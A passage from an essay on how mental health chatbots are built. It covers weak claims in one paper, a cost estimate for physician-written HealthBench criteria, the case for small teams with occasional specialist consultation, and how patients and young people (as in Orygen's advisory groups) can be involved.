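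Two of their supporting claims are also weaker than they look. They report that 19.6% of chatbots had interdisciplinary teams, but the figure refers to papers. Cho and colleagues counted 20 of 102 as interdisciplinary, based on affiliations. They also say that the European Union's AI Act classifies mental health chatbots as high-risk, but they cite the 2021 proposal instead of the law passed in 2024. Under the final law, the classification depends largely on a chatbot's intended purpose, including whether it is a medical device.

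It is possible to make a rough estimate of one cost. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, calls the cost of having experts write criteria "prohibitive". HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. If each took a physician five minutes, at $100 an hour, the bill would be:

48,562 × 5 / 60 × $100 ≈ $405,000

A large AI company could easily afford that, but it is four times what Google gave the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon for their study of companion chatbots. A university team would probably need to run a smaller test or have a language model draft the criteria.

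Coordination also becomes harder as a team grows. A team of four has six pairs of people who may need to understand each other, and a team of ten has 45. There is a case for smaller teams, though Drakos and colleagues don't make it. An engineer and one clinician may do better than a committee if the task is narrow, good guidance exists, and mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. Showing the right helpline for each country and collecting a sleep diary are both tasks of this kind. Teams also don't need a lawyer at every meeting when they are building an early prototype that no patient will use.

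Building a chatbot that will talk for weeks with people who may be psychotic takes more kinds of expertise, because its mistakes are harder to notice and professionals disagree about what it should say. Even then, most specialists don't have to attend every meeting. A small core team could consult them before choosing a problem, when writing definitions, and before release, while the product can still be changed. Teams are most likely to skip the first consultation, though it may take only a few hours. Nobody has shown by experiment that it leads to better chatbots, but changing a plan is clearly cheaper than retraining a model.

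### A place for patients

Patients and other users know things that neither clinicians nor engineers can easily guess. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports on interviews with users and mental health professionals about models that refuse requests. Both groups wanted a model to explain its limits early. One user reasoned that if Google knows a lot, AI "should know everything" about mental health. The professionals worried about expectations like this, but it was a user who showed how someone might form them.

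In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders asked for signposts to crisis services and clear routes to human help more than for prohibitions. They also wanted to control what a model remembers and to be able to use it with their therapist. If users had been consulted about OpenAI's safety summaries, they might first have asked to read them.

Orygen Digital has given young people a permanent role. An advisory group of 10 to 12 serves for two years, other groups help design particular products, and a looser network takes part for shorter periods. Two years is long enough for advisers to learn how the organisation works and see whether it acted on last year's advice. Cross and colleagues stress that involving young people in this way requires sustained funding. They don't test whether it improves young people's health, so the argument for it is partly that it is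 fair to those who will use the products.

A dozen advisers can't speak for every patient, and patients well enough to attend meetings may differ from those who aren't. Orygen worked with young people who had experienced social anxiety to develop a virtual-reality therapy for it. Some participants still missed sessions because they couldn't bring themselves to turn down a work shift or ask for a lift. Advisers who can speak up in a group may have forgotten how hard it is to do these things.

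Orygen therefore also does research with young people who choose not to use its products. An AI company could similarly ask users why they closed a chat after seeing a helpline number, if they had agreed beforehand to answer such questions.
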